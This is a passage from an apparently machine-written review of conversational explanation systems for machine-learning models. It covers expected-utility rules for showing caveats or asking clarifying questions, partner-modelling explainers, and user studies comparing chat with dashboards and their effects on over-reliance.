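Horvitz proposed a way to weigh the benefits of initiative against its drawbacks. When a user opens an email, his example program, LookOut, estimates how likely the user is to want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut does nothing, asks the user, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment. It chooses the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

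The same rule can determine whether to add a caveat to Ana's attribution. Let *p* be the probability that the officer has misread it, and suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | Officer has misread it | Officer has read it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Show the caveat | 1 | 0.6 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1 |

The expected utilities are

caveat = 1 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p

silence = 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

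They are equal when 1.4p = 0.4, so the caveat is worth showing if the probability of a misreading is above 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. In general, the threshold is

cost of a needless caveat ÷ (cost of a needless caveat + benefit of a needed one).

Here a needless caveat costs 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a needed one brings a benefit of 1 − 0 = 1. These values are judgements, and the threshold changes with them:

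| Situation | Changed value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As above | None | 0.29 |
| The caveat is one line under the chart | Needless caveat worth 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The caveat is a pop-up that the officer has to close | Needless caveat worth 0.3 | 0.41 |
| The misreading would do little harm | Silence worth 0.7 despite a misreading | 0.57 |

A designer who shortens a caveat can therefore justify showing it much more often.

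Horvitz also considers asking the user as a third option. Suppose the system could offer a button labelled "What doesn't this chart show?", worth 0.8 if the officer has misread the chart and 0.9 if not. With the original values for the other two options, silence is best when *p* is below 0.11, the button is best between 0.11 and 0.6, and the caveat is best above 0.6.

This seems to favour suggested questions, but the value of 0.8 holds only if most people who have misread the chart click the button. If half of them ignore it, the value for this group might fall to 0.4, and suggested questions would then be the best option only between 0.20 and 0.33. They work well for people who know they are unsure, but less well for people who are confident and wrong.

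LookOut lets users change the values or set the two thresholds directly. It also has a manual mode, where it acts only if the user clicks its icon. In that mode, users can have it display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted. A conversational explainer could similarly put a small mark beside a chart instead of showing the full caveat.

### Ask or guess?

The rule also applies to ambiguous requests. Suppose the officer has been discussing Ana and Carla and types, "What if her income were 45?" The system can answer for the applicant it thinks the officer means, or it can ask. If a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess 0 and a clarifying question 0.8, since asking leads to the right answer but takes an extra turn, then the expected value of guessing is the probability that the guess is correct. The system should therefore ask unless it is more than 80% sure.

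A wrong guess does less harm if the reply repeats the applicant's name. If that raises the value of a wrong guess to 0.6, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4p and the threshold for guessing falls to 0.5. With only two candidates, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system would never need to ask. But if the officer notices only half of the wrong guesses, a wrong guess is worth 0.3 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.71.

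The language models that silently chose patient 0 in the heart-disease benchmark had no basis for guessing. With hundreds of patients on file, *p* would be close to zero, so asking would be better under any of these values.

### Where the probabilities could come from

LookOut's probabilities came from a text classifier, which Horvitz's team trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The program could then keep learning from its users' behavior. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a relevant example.

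A conversational explainer has no equally convenient signal that a user has misread an explanation. An officer who draws the wrong conclusion from Ana's attribution may close the file, just as one who understood it would. Developers would therefore have to collect examples of misreadings by testing people's understanding.

In the *Explanation Navigator* experiment, people who had seen only attributions were asked questions that attributions couldn't answer, and they failed to recognise this limit about 71% of the time. This is a rough starting estimate, and it applies only to people who are trying to answer such a question. If one officer in five is thinking about what Ana should change, the chance that any given officer has made this mistake is about 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.14. That is below 0.29, so the system should stay silent. If the officer then types, "So paying off her debt wouldn't help?",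 the probability rises to 0.71 or more, well above 0.29, and the caveat is worth showing.

A system could estimate how likely it is that "her" means Ana by having its language model interpret the request several times and counting how often it chooses Ana. Developers would need to check these estimates on requests whose meaning they know, because a language model can make the same mistake every time.

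Horvitz's team recorded how long people spent on an email before they called up the scheduling service. The delay grew with the length of the message, up to a limit, so LookOut waits longer to offer help with longer messages. A pop-up about an attribution chart should probably also wait until the officer has had time to read the chart.

### Systems that model the user

Instead of using one probability for everyone, a system can estimate what a particular user needs. Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), in *SNAPE-PM*, describe an adaptive explainer that teaches the board game Quarto. It has a *partner model*, a set of estimates about the user that it revises throughout the conversation. Users can click a smiley to show whether they have understood, or type a question. The system draws four estimates from this behaviour:

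| Estimate | Main evidence | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Positive feedback | More comparisons with other games |
| Mental load | Slower typing and more deletions than the user's own average | Fewer facts at a time |
| Attentiveness | How often the user gives any feedback | More examples and comparisons, less repetition |
| Cooperativeness | Typed questions | Silence is more likely to count as understanding |

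The system also keeps an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the user has understood each fact about the game. It predicts this value for every way of presenting a new fact. For a simple fact and a user with expertise *E*, also between 0 and 1, the formulas are

plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5E)

comparison with another game: 0.5 × (1 + E²)

For a beginner with an expertise of 0.3, the plain statement scores 0.575 and the comparison 0.545. For an experienced player with an expertise of 0.8, the comparison scores higher, at 0.82 against 0.70. The two score the same at an expertise of 0.5. After each user reaction, the system updates its estimates, simulates possible continuations of the conversation and picks the next step with the best expected result.

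Robrecht and colleagues tested the system on simulated users. The explanation took an average of 135 steps for a user who gave mostly positive feedback and 482 for one who gave mostly negative feedback. This shows that the system adapts, but not that adapting helps users. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) provides better evidence from an online experiment with real users, which compared the system with one that didn't adapt and one that adapted only to what the user knew. Users understood better with the full partner model.

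This may not carry over to model explanations. People who want to play Quarto need all the rules, so it is clear what the system has to cover, whereas a loan officer may need only one fact about Ana. Positive feedback is also a poor guide when people confidently misread explanations. If an officer misunderstood the zero for Ana's debt and clicked a happy smiley, this system would treat the officer as an expert and move on.

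### Checking what the user has understood

A test question gives the system better evidence than a smiley. Suppose that 20% of officers have misread Ana's attribution. If 80% of those officers say "OK", as do 90% of the rest, the probability that an officer who says "OK" has misread it is

0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.18,

which is hardly different from 20%. Now suppose the system asks what would happen to Ana's score if she paid off her debt. If 90% of those who have misread the attribution get this wrong, and 20% of the others do too, a wrong answer raises the probability of a misreading to 0.53. A correct answer lowers it to 0.03. With the threshold of 0.29, the system should show the caveat after a wrong answer and stay silent after a correct one.

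Test questions take time and can seem patronising, so asking one after every chart would be hard to justify. Asking one before an officer sends Ana advice about what to change would be easier to justify.

Developers can also instruct a language model to check understanding. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. The model explained Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle to 277 people, for up to 15 minutes each. In half the conditions, they instructed the model only to act as an explainer. In the others, they also instructed it to keep finding out what the person had understood and to adapt its explanation to that.

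With the longer instructions, the language model tested people's prior knowledge and checked their understanding more often. People sent more messages (an average of 9.3, up from 8.2), offered their own explanations more often, and rated the model's teaching behaviour higher. But their scores on a comprehension test were practically the same, at 74.6% with the longer instructions and 75.1% with the basic ones. Scores on questions about applying what they had learned did not differ significantly either.

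The longer instructions produced more very good and more very poor comprehension scores, which the averages don't show, possibly because the language model was better at asking questions than at adapting its explanations. In the 14 conversations where someone signalled that they didn't understand, a standard measure of reading difficulty then fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. Newer language models may adapt more reliably.

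People who explained more of the topic themselves tended to score higher on the comprehension test. The correlation was weak, and people who already understood the topic may have been more willing to explain it. But it fits with earlier research in which explaining something to oneself improved understanding. A conversational explainer could therefore ask the officer to predict a score before showing it, such as Ana's score without her debt. It could check the answer by running the lender's formula, which gives 0.9, so it would not have to rely on a language model to mark it.

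## Do people understand and use a model better when they can question it?

Experiments on this question measure different abilities. One is looking up a fact, as when a loan officer uses the explainer to find which feature lowered Ana's score most. Another is predicting what the model would do with a new applicant once the explainer is closed, which takes some understanding of the model. A third is noticing and overruling a mistake, such as a recommendation to refuse someone who would have repaid. A system can make looking things up much easier without helping anyone overrule a bad recommendation.

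### Looking up an answer with the tool open

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, using a model that predicts diabetes. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine-learning training, and 13 people with at least graduate-level knowledge of machine learning. Everyone used both tools, in random order, and answered five multiple-choice questions with each. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the model's prediction for a particular patient. People who couldn't find the answer could choose "Could not determine".

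| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Machine-learning group, dashboard | Machine-learning group, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it, so it counts giving up as not finding the answer. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

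Training in machine learning didn't seem to help with the dashboard. In both groups, nearly half of the mistakes came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them with the dashboard, people had to open the right tab, select the patient and then rank the features. With TalkToModel, they could type the question almost word for word and read the reply.

The study therefore shows how much effort a conversation saves when someone already has a clear question. Participants always had the tool when they answered, so the study didn't test what they had learned about the diabetes model. The result also depends on the questions. When Nguyen and colleagues included some that needed several turns, laypeople using the same system, TalkToModel, got only 59% right.

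Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, but only 7 of the 13 machine-learning specialists agreed. One specialist wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

Two small studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with the Explainability Assistant. Krjutškov and colleagues asked three energy specialists, each with 10 to 20 years of experience, five questions per tool about forecasts for an office building. The specialists got 15 out of 15 answers right with the Assistant and 14 out of 15 with the dashboard. All three used the dashboard first, so they had already had practice when they used the Assistant. Their ratings of the two tools differed more. All three gave the Assistant the top mark for ease of use. They also gave it the top mark for whether they would use it again, where the dashboard got between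 2 and 4 out of 5.

Barbu and colleagues varied the order in which participants used the Assistant and the dashboard in their study of the heart-disease model. All five participants could find a patient's prediction and test a single change with either tool. The tools differed most clearly when participants looked for one patient's main feature, which four people found with the Assistant and nobody found with the dashboard. Participants typically rated the Assistant two points higher out of five for ease of use, clarity and their own sense of understanding, but no higher for trust or likely future use. The most experienced clinician rated the tools equally on almost everything.

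Unlike a dashboard, a chat interface can lead people to mistake its language model for the model that makes the predictions, as one participant did with the heart-disease model. They may then trust a prediction because the chat is articulate, even though a small decision tree produced it.

Of the three interviewees who asked for a combined tool, one wanted a chat panel inside the dashboard and another wanted charts inside the chat. A radiotherapy student said that a dashboard looks more professional in a clinic because it shows that its operator has expertise. The researchers discarded five submissions that showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation.

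### What people know once the tool is closed

Mindlin and colleagues tested understanding by asking people to predict what their income model would say. One group clicked on questions to get explanations, while the comparison group got the same explanations in a written report. The experiment had three stages:

1. People judged a set of cases by intuition alone.
2. They predicted the result for new cases, saw the model's answer and the explanations, and then predicted the answer for a slightly altered version of each case.
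3. They went back to the original cases and predicted the model's answers without any help.

The two groups did about equally well in the first stage. In the last stage, those who had clicked on questions did significantly better (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. In the report group, people's first scores correlated with their final ones (r = 0.43), which suggests that many readers' final scores were close to what they had scored by intuition.

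The experiment began with 200 people, but the researchers analysed only 107. They excluded some people for giving "Work Life Balance" as a reason in the final test. This was a random feature they had added, and the explanations always ranked it as least important. The researchers meant the exclusion as an attention check, but some of those people may have paid attention and misunderstood the explanations, and the experiment was measuring understanding. The result therefore applies to people who had already grasped part of the explanation.

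The users in this experiment could only choose questions from a list. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let people ask anything and had human experts secretly write the replies, a method known as a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. It shows what conversation can achieve when the answers are good, even if software can't yet provide them.

The 120 participants looked at explanations of three neural networks that classify photographs. For each of five photographs, all three networks gave the same answer, and coloured areas showed which parts of the picture each had relied on. Participants picked the network they thought would be most accurate on new pictures. A network that recognises an animal by several distinctive parts of its body is more likely to be accurate than one that relies on the background. Half of the participants then chatted with what was supposedly the system,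 while the other half read about the explanations for 15 minutes. Afterwards, everyone repeated the test. Conversation significantly improved people's choices, their sense of understanding and their trust in the explanations. Reading did not significantly improve any of these, and it made people less inclined to accept the explanations.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the hidden expert with software. They had LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also process images, write thousands of practice conversations about explanations. A second program filtered out replies that seemed false, and the researchers then trained the model on the rest. Sixty people took the same kind of test before and after talking to the tuned model, talking to the original model or rereading the explanations. The figures below are averages over four explanation methods.

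| Group (20 people each) | Correct choices, before → after | Felt understanding (1–7), before → after | Trust in the explanations (1–7), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| Original language model | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| Tuned language model | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

The difference in improvement between the groups was statistically significant, but each group made only 100 choices, so the tuned model's advantage over the original was 13 extra correct choices. Each combination of group and explanation method had only five people.

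The choice of explanation method made at least as much difference as the conversation. With Grad-CAM, which lays a heat map over the picture, people chose correctly almost 80% of the time before any conversation. With Integrated Gradients, they chose correctly only 44% of the time, even after talking to the tuned model. Developers might therefore gain more from using an explanation that people can understand without help than from building a better chatbot to clarify a confusing explanation.

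The test also used examples that were unusually favorable to the explanations. The researchers wanted to know whether people could read an explanation that contained the answer, so they picked photographs for which the more accurate networks had the more sensible-looking explanations. In practice, a more accurate model doesn't always have the better-looking explanation. The software also still made factual errors. Three annotators checked 30 replies from each model and judged about 17% of the tuned model's replies and 28% of the original's to be wrong.

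### A chat against well-written answers

In all three of these experiments, the comparison group had only a report or a second reading. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave the comparison group a panel of fixed questions and answers, which the researchers had written from the questions people asked in earlier trials. The other group could question a language-model assistant. Both groups worked with a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day, and both saw charts of how each feature affected the prediction.

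The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data, so that it made mistakes a careful person could spot, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true number of rentals each time. They then lost access to the assistant or the answer panel, predicted rentals for new cases, and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

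| Test | Chat | Fixed answers | Model alone or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | 17% (guessing) |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model) |

None of the differences between the chat and the fixed answers was statistically significant. With only 42 participants, the experiment can't rule out a useful advantage for either format. On questions about how the model works, the published test result is compatible with chat users scoring anywhere from about 15 percentage points higher to about 9 points lower. Kruschel and colleagues, however, don't expect a much larger sample to change the findings.

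They suggest several reasons why the chat didn't help. People made little use of it, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment. The task may have been too easy to raise many questions. The model was also of a type that people can understand directly from its charts, so there may have been little left for the chat to explain.

Another possibility is that people don't need a conversation if someone has already written good answers to the usual questions. Mindlin and colleagues' report contained every explanation, so readers had to find the relevant parts themselves. Clicking on questions spared people that work, but a short list of well-chosen answers would too. A conversation would then help most where designers can't predict the questions.

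Participants in both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but this doesn't prove that they understood it. Anyone who knows that few people cycle in strong winds can correct a forecast without understanding how the model produced it. Kruschel and colleagues therefore also asked about the model itself, and scores on those questions were modest.

### Feeling informed and being informed

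People's own sense of how well they understand a model is a poor substitute for a test. Mindlin and colleagues' clickable questions helped people predict what the model would do, but those people felt no surer that they understood it than people who read the report. In the *Explanation Navigator* experiment, users of the full system did much better on the test than people who had only the explanation, but they didn't find the explanation significantly easier to understand.

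By contrast, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study felt considerably better informed after talking to the original LLaVA-1.5, but their choices improved only a little. The chatbot got more than a quarter of its replies wrong. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have undervalued the clickable questions and overvalued this chatbot.

Trust ratings have a similar weakness. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on a model's advice. To find out whether people rely on a model too much, researchers have to watch what they do when it is wrong.

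### What people do when the model is wrong

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 online workers who judged loan applications. For each of ten applications, the workers first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the model's advice and could change their decision. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three.

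Five groups got different kinds of help along with the advice:

- no explanations at all
- a dashboard with five kinds of explanation
- a chat in which people picked their questions with buttons and menus
- the same chat, steered towards the three features that the person had named as most important for the first decision
- a chat with an agent running on the language model GPT-4, to which people could type whatever they liked

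The main measure of over-reliance is *relative self-reliance*. It covers only cases where a person's first decision was right and the model's advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = correct first decisions kept ÷ correct first decisions that the model contradicted

Suppose a loan officer wants to approve two applicants who would repay, and the model advises refusing both. If the officer keeps only one approval, their relative self-reliance is 0.5. The opposite measure, *relative AI reliance*, is the share of wrong first decisions that people corrected when the model's advice was right. Someone who always follows the model scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. Ideal use would score 1 on both.

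| | No explanations | Dashboard | Chat with buttons | Steered chat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

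Every kind of explanation made people significantly less likely to stand by a correct decision. This effect was significantly worse with the language-model agent than with a dashboard, but not with a scripted chat. Compared with no explanation, only the chat with buttons made people significantly more likely to accept good advice.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because following the model more often helped people on some applications and hurt them on others. In a pilot test, 20 people without any advice got about 60% right. Someone who always followed the model would have got 70% right, more than any group's average. Over-reliance did little visible harm in this study because the model was more accurate than most of the people using it. If a recession reduced the model's accuracy to 50%, the same over-reliance would lead to many wrong decisions.

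The self-reliance figures are rough because only three of the model's recommendations were wrong. Each person had at most three chances to resist a wrong recommendation, and someone with one chance could score only 0 or 1. The figures for the group without explanations also seem inconsistent. Its members changed their minds in 31% of all disagreements with the model, but the two reliance measures imply that they did so 35% of the time when the advice was right and 43% when it was wrong. Any one person's overall rate must lie between the other two, so the averages probably weight people differently, perhaps by counting those who never had a relevant case as 0. That would make self-reliance look lower than it was. This problem probably affected all the groups, so the differences between them are more informative than the individual values.

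The result for the language-model agent needs extra caution. He and colleagues registered their plans for the other four groups in advance but added this one later, so the comparison is exploratory. The researchers also set the pay at £4 for an expected half hour, and people in this group took about twice that long. People doing an overlong, badly paid task may accept the model's advice just to finish.

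He and colleagues tested whether the conversational interface led to better understanding than the dashboard and found no support for this, although they write in their abstract that it did. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. The researchers also asked people to name the three features most important for their decisions, and compared these with the model's SHAP ranking. On this measure, the group with the language-model agent did significantly worse than the other three groups that had explanations.

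### Is an illusion of understanding to blame?

He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, a psychology term for people's common belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. On this account, a loan officer who can request five kinds of explanation feels well informed about the model, especially if the chat is fluent, and so stops checking its advice.

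Some of their data fit this idea. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features were less likely to stand by a correct decision (r = −0.29). But so were people whose own top features matched the model's (r = −0.30). These people actually knew what the model relied on, and they may have adopted its way of judging applicants, including its mistakes.

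The language-model agent also didn't win people over by making them trust the model more. People who used it reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, though the difference wasn't significant. To detect the illusion directly, psychologists usually ask people to rate their understanding, explain the thing in detail, and then rate their understanding again. A sharp drop in the second rating reveals the illusion. The study by He and colleagues didn't include such a test.

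Another possible explanation comes from the chat logs. People sent the agent 1,946 messages, about three per application, and some asked for its opinion, such as whether it thought the application was creditworthy. If the agent then repeats the loan model's prediction in its own words, the officer may mistake its answer for a second, independent opinion.

### Can fluent text hide a bad prediction?

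Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied the effect of an explanation's wording. They had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, write short explanations from the SHAP values of a model that predicts a French household's weekly electricity use. Such explanations had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in an earlier study. The researchers now tested whether they were also useful in practice.

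GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also served as the readers, or "judges", in these experiments, in place of people. They carried out five tasks, with or without the written explanation, and made 2,730 judgements in total.

| Task for the judge | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the prediction is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a separate test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
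| The same test, with a text about a different week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Say how the prediction would change if the inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable prediction | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The written explanation made no significant difference to accuracy in the first five rows. For the last two, the researchers corrupted some of the inputs by making past electricity use look low in the cold months and high in the warm ones, then ran the model and SHAP on the corrupted data. The judges missed most of the resulting bad predictions without the written explanation, and they missed more with it.

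The explanations of the bad predictions described the SHAP values accurately, but they presented the low winter consumption figures as if they made sense. A language model with general knowledge of the seasons might have flagged them as strange. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the prediction model and still make a worthless prediction look reasonable.

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that text raises confidence regardless of its content. In the test with mismatched texts, the judges' average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the right text and to 3.90 with a text about another week. The increase with the mismatched text was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). In the first task, the text did not significantly increase confidence beyond the level reached with the figures it described.

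It is unknown how far these results apply to people. The researchers think the effect could be larger in humans, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing, but someone who pays an electricity bill might also immediately notice an impossible claim about winter. The language models used as judges are now fairly old, and newer ones may be harder to convince. The experiments also used single explanations, so a reader with doubts could not ask a follow-up question.

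### Remedies for over-reliance

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is *cognitive forcing*, designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. For example, the system might hold back its advice until the user has made a decision. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by He and colleagues, such measures reduced over-reliance.

However, making people decide first is not always enough. In the study by He and colleagues, participants decided first on every application, but they still gave up most of their correct decisions when the model disagreed and an explanation was available. The loan officer may also have to compare reasons, for instance by saying what the model has overlooked before changing a decision.

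Tim Miller has proposed a more thorough change called *evaluative AI*. The system gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and lets them decide, instead of recommending a decision and defending it. If the officer is inclined to approve Dev, it might reply that his debt is below average but his income and short time in the job count against him.

He and colleagues based their steered chat on this idea. The chat related each explanation to the three features the person had first named, and encouraged people to explore those features further. Self-reliance was 0.26 with the steered chat and 0.23 with the ordinary chat, which is not a significant difference. But the steered chat tested only part of Miller's proposal, since people still saw the model's recommendation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* gives the proposal some support, as it found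 that arguments on both sides of an answer led to the least false trust.

Teaching people about the model's weaknesses is another option. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on a system's limitations reduced over-reliance. Kruschel and colleagues' bike-rental experiment is also encouraging. Its participants knew from the start that the model was imperfect, saw it fail on eight practice cases, and then made better predictions than it did. However, the experiment had no comparison group without this practice, and half of the practice cases were failures, a far higher share than people would meet in normal use.

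Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning when a case looks unlike the model's training data. It should appear before the explanation and come from a statistical check, so that a language model can't tone it down. The warning addresses the weak point in their experiment, but they didn't test it. It would also miss mistakes about ordinary-looking cases, and a lender will have many of those.

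### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Dialogue compared with | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | 58 | Dashboard | Look up answers | Dialogue much faster and more accurate |
| Krjutškov and colleagues | 3 | Dashboard | Look up answers | 15 of 15 correct against 14 of 15 |
| Barbu and colleagues | 5 | Dashboard | Look up answers | Dialogue better on one patient's main feature |
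| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 | Report with all the explanations | Predict the model afterwards | Dialogue better |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 120 | Reading | Pick the best network afterwards | Dialogue with a hidden expert better |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 60 | Rereading | Pick the best network afterwards | Tuned chatbot better |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 | Fixed written answers | Answer questions about the model and correct its predictions | No significant difference |
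| He and colleagues | 306 | Dashboard, or no explanations | Decide whether to follow advice | No significant difference in accuracy, more over-reliance with a language-model agent |

The results vary partly because some studies had only three or five participants, too few to support firm conclusions. They also depend on what dialogue was compared with. Dialogue did best against tools that left people to find the relevant explanation themselves, but it had no measurable advantage over answers that someone had chosen and written with the users' questions in mind.

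How much people had to do may also have made a difference. In Mindlin and colleagues' study, users saw no explanations until they clicked on a question, so they had to think about what they wanted to know. In the bike-rental experiment, people already had the charts in front of them and could ignore the assistant.

Whether questioning helps probably depends mainly on whether the explanations contain what people need. A good reply can tell someone what the colours on a photograph mean or which feature mattered most for one patient. In He and colleagues' experiment, people needed to know whether the model was wrong about a particular applicant, but all five kinds of explanation described only how the model had reached its advice. Suppose Ana has large savings, which the lender's formula ignores. The officer could ask the explainer any number of questions about her income, debt and years in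 the job without learning that she would have repaid the loan.
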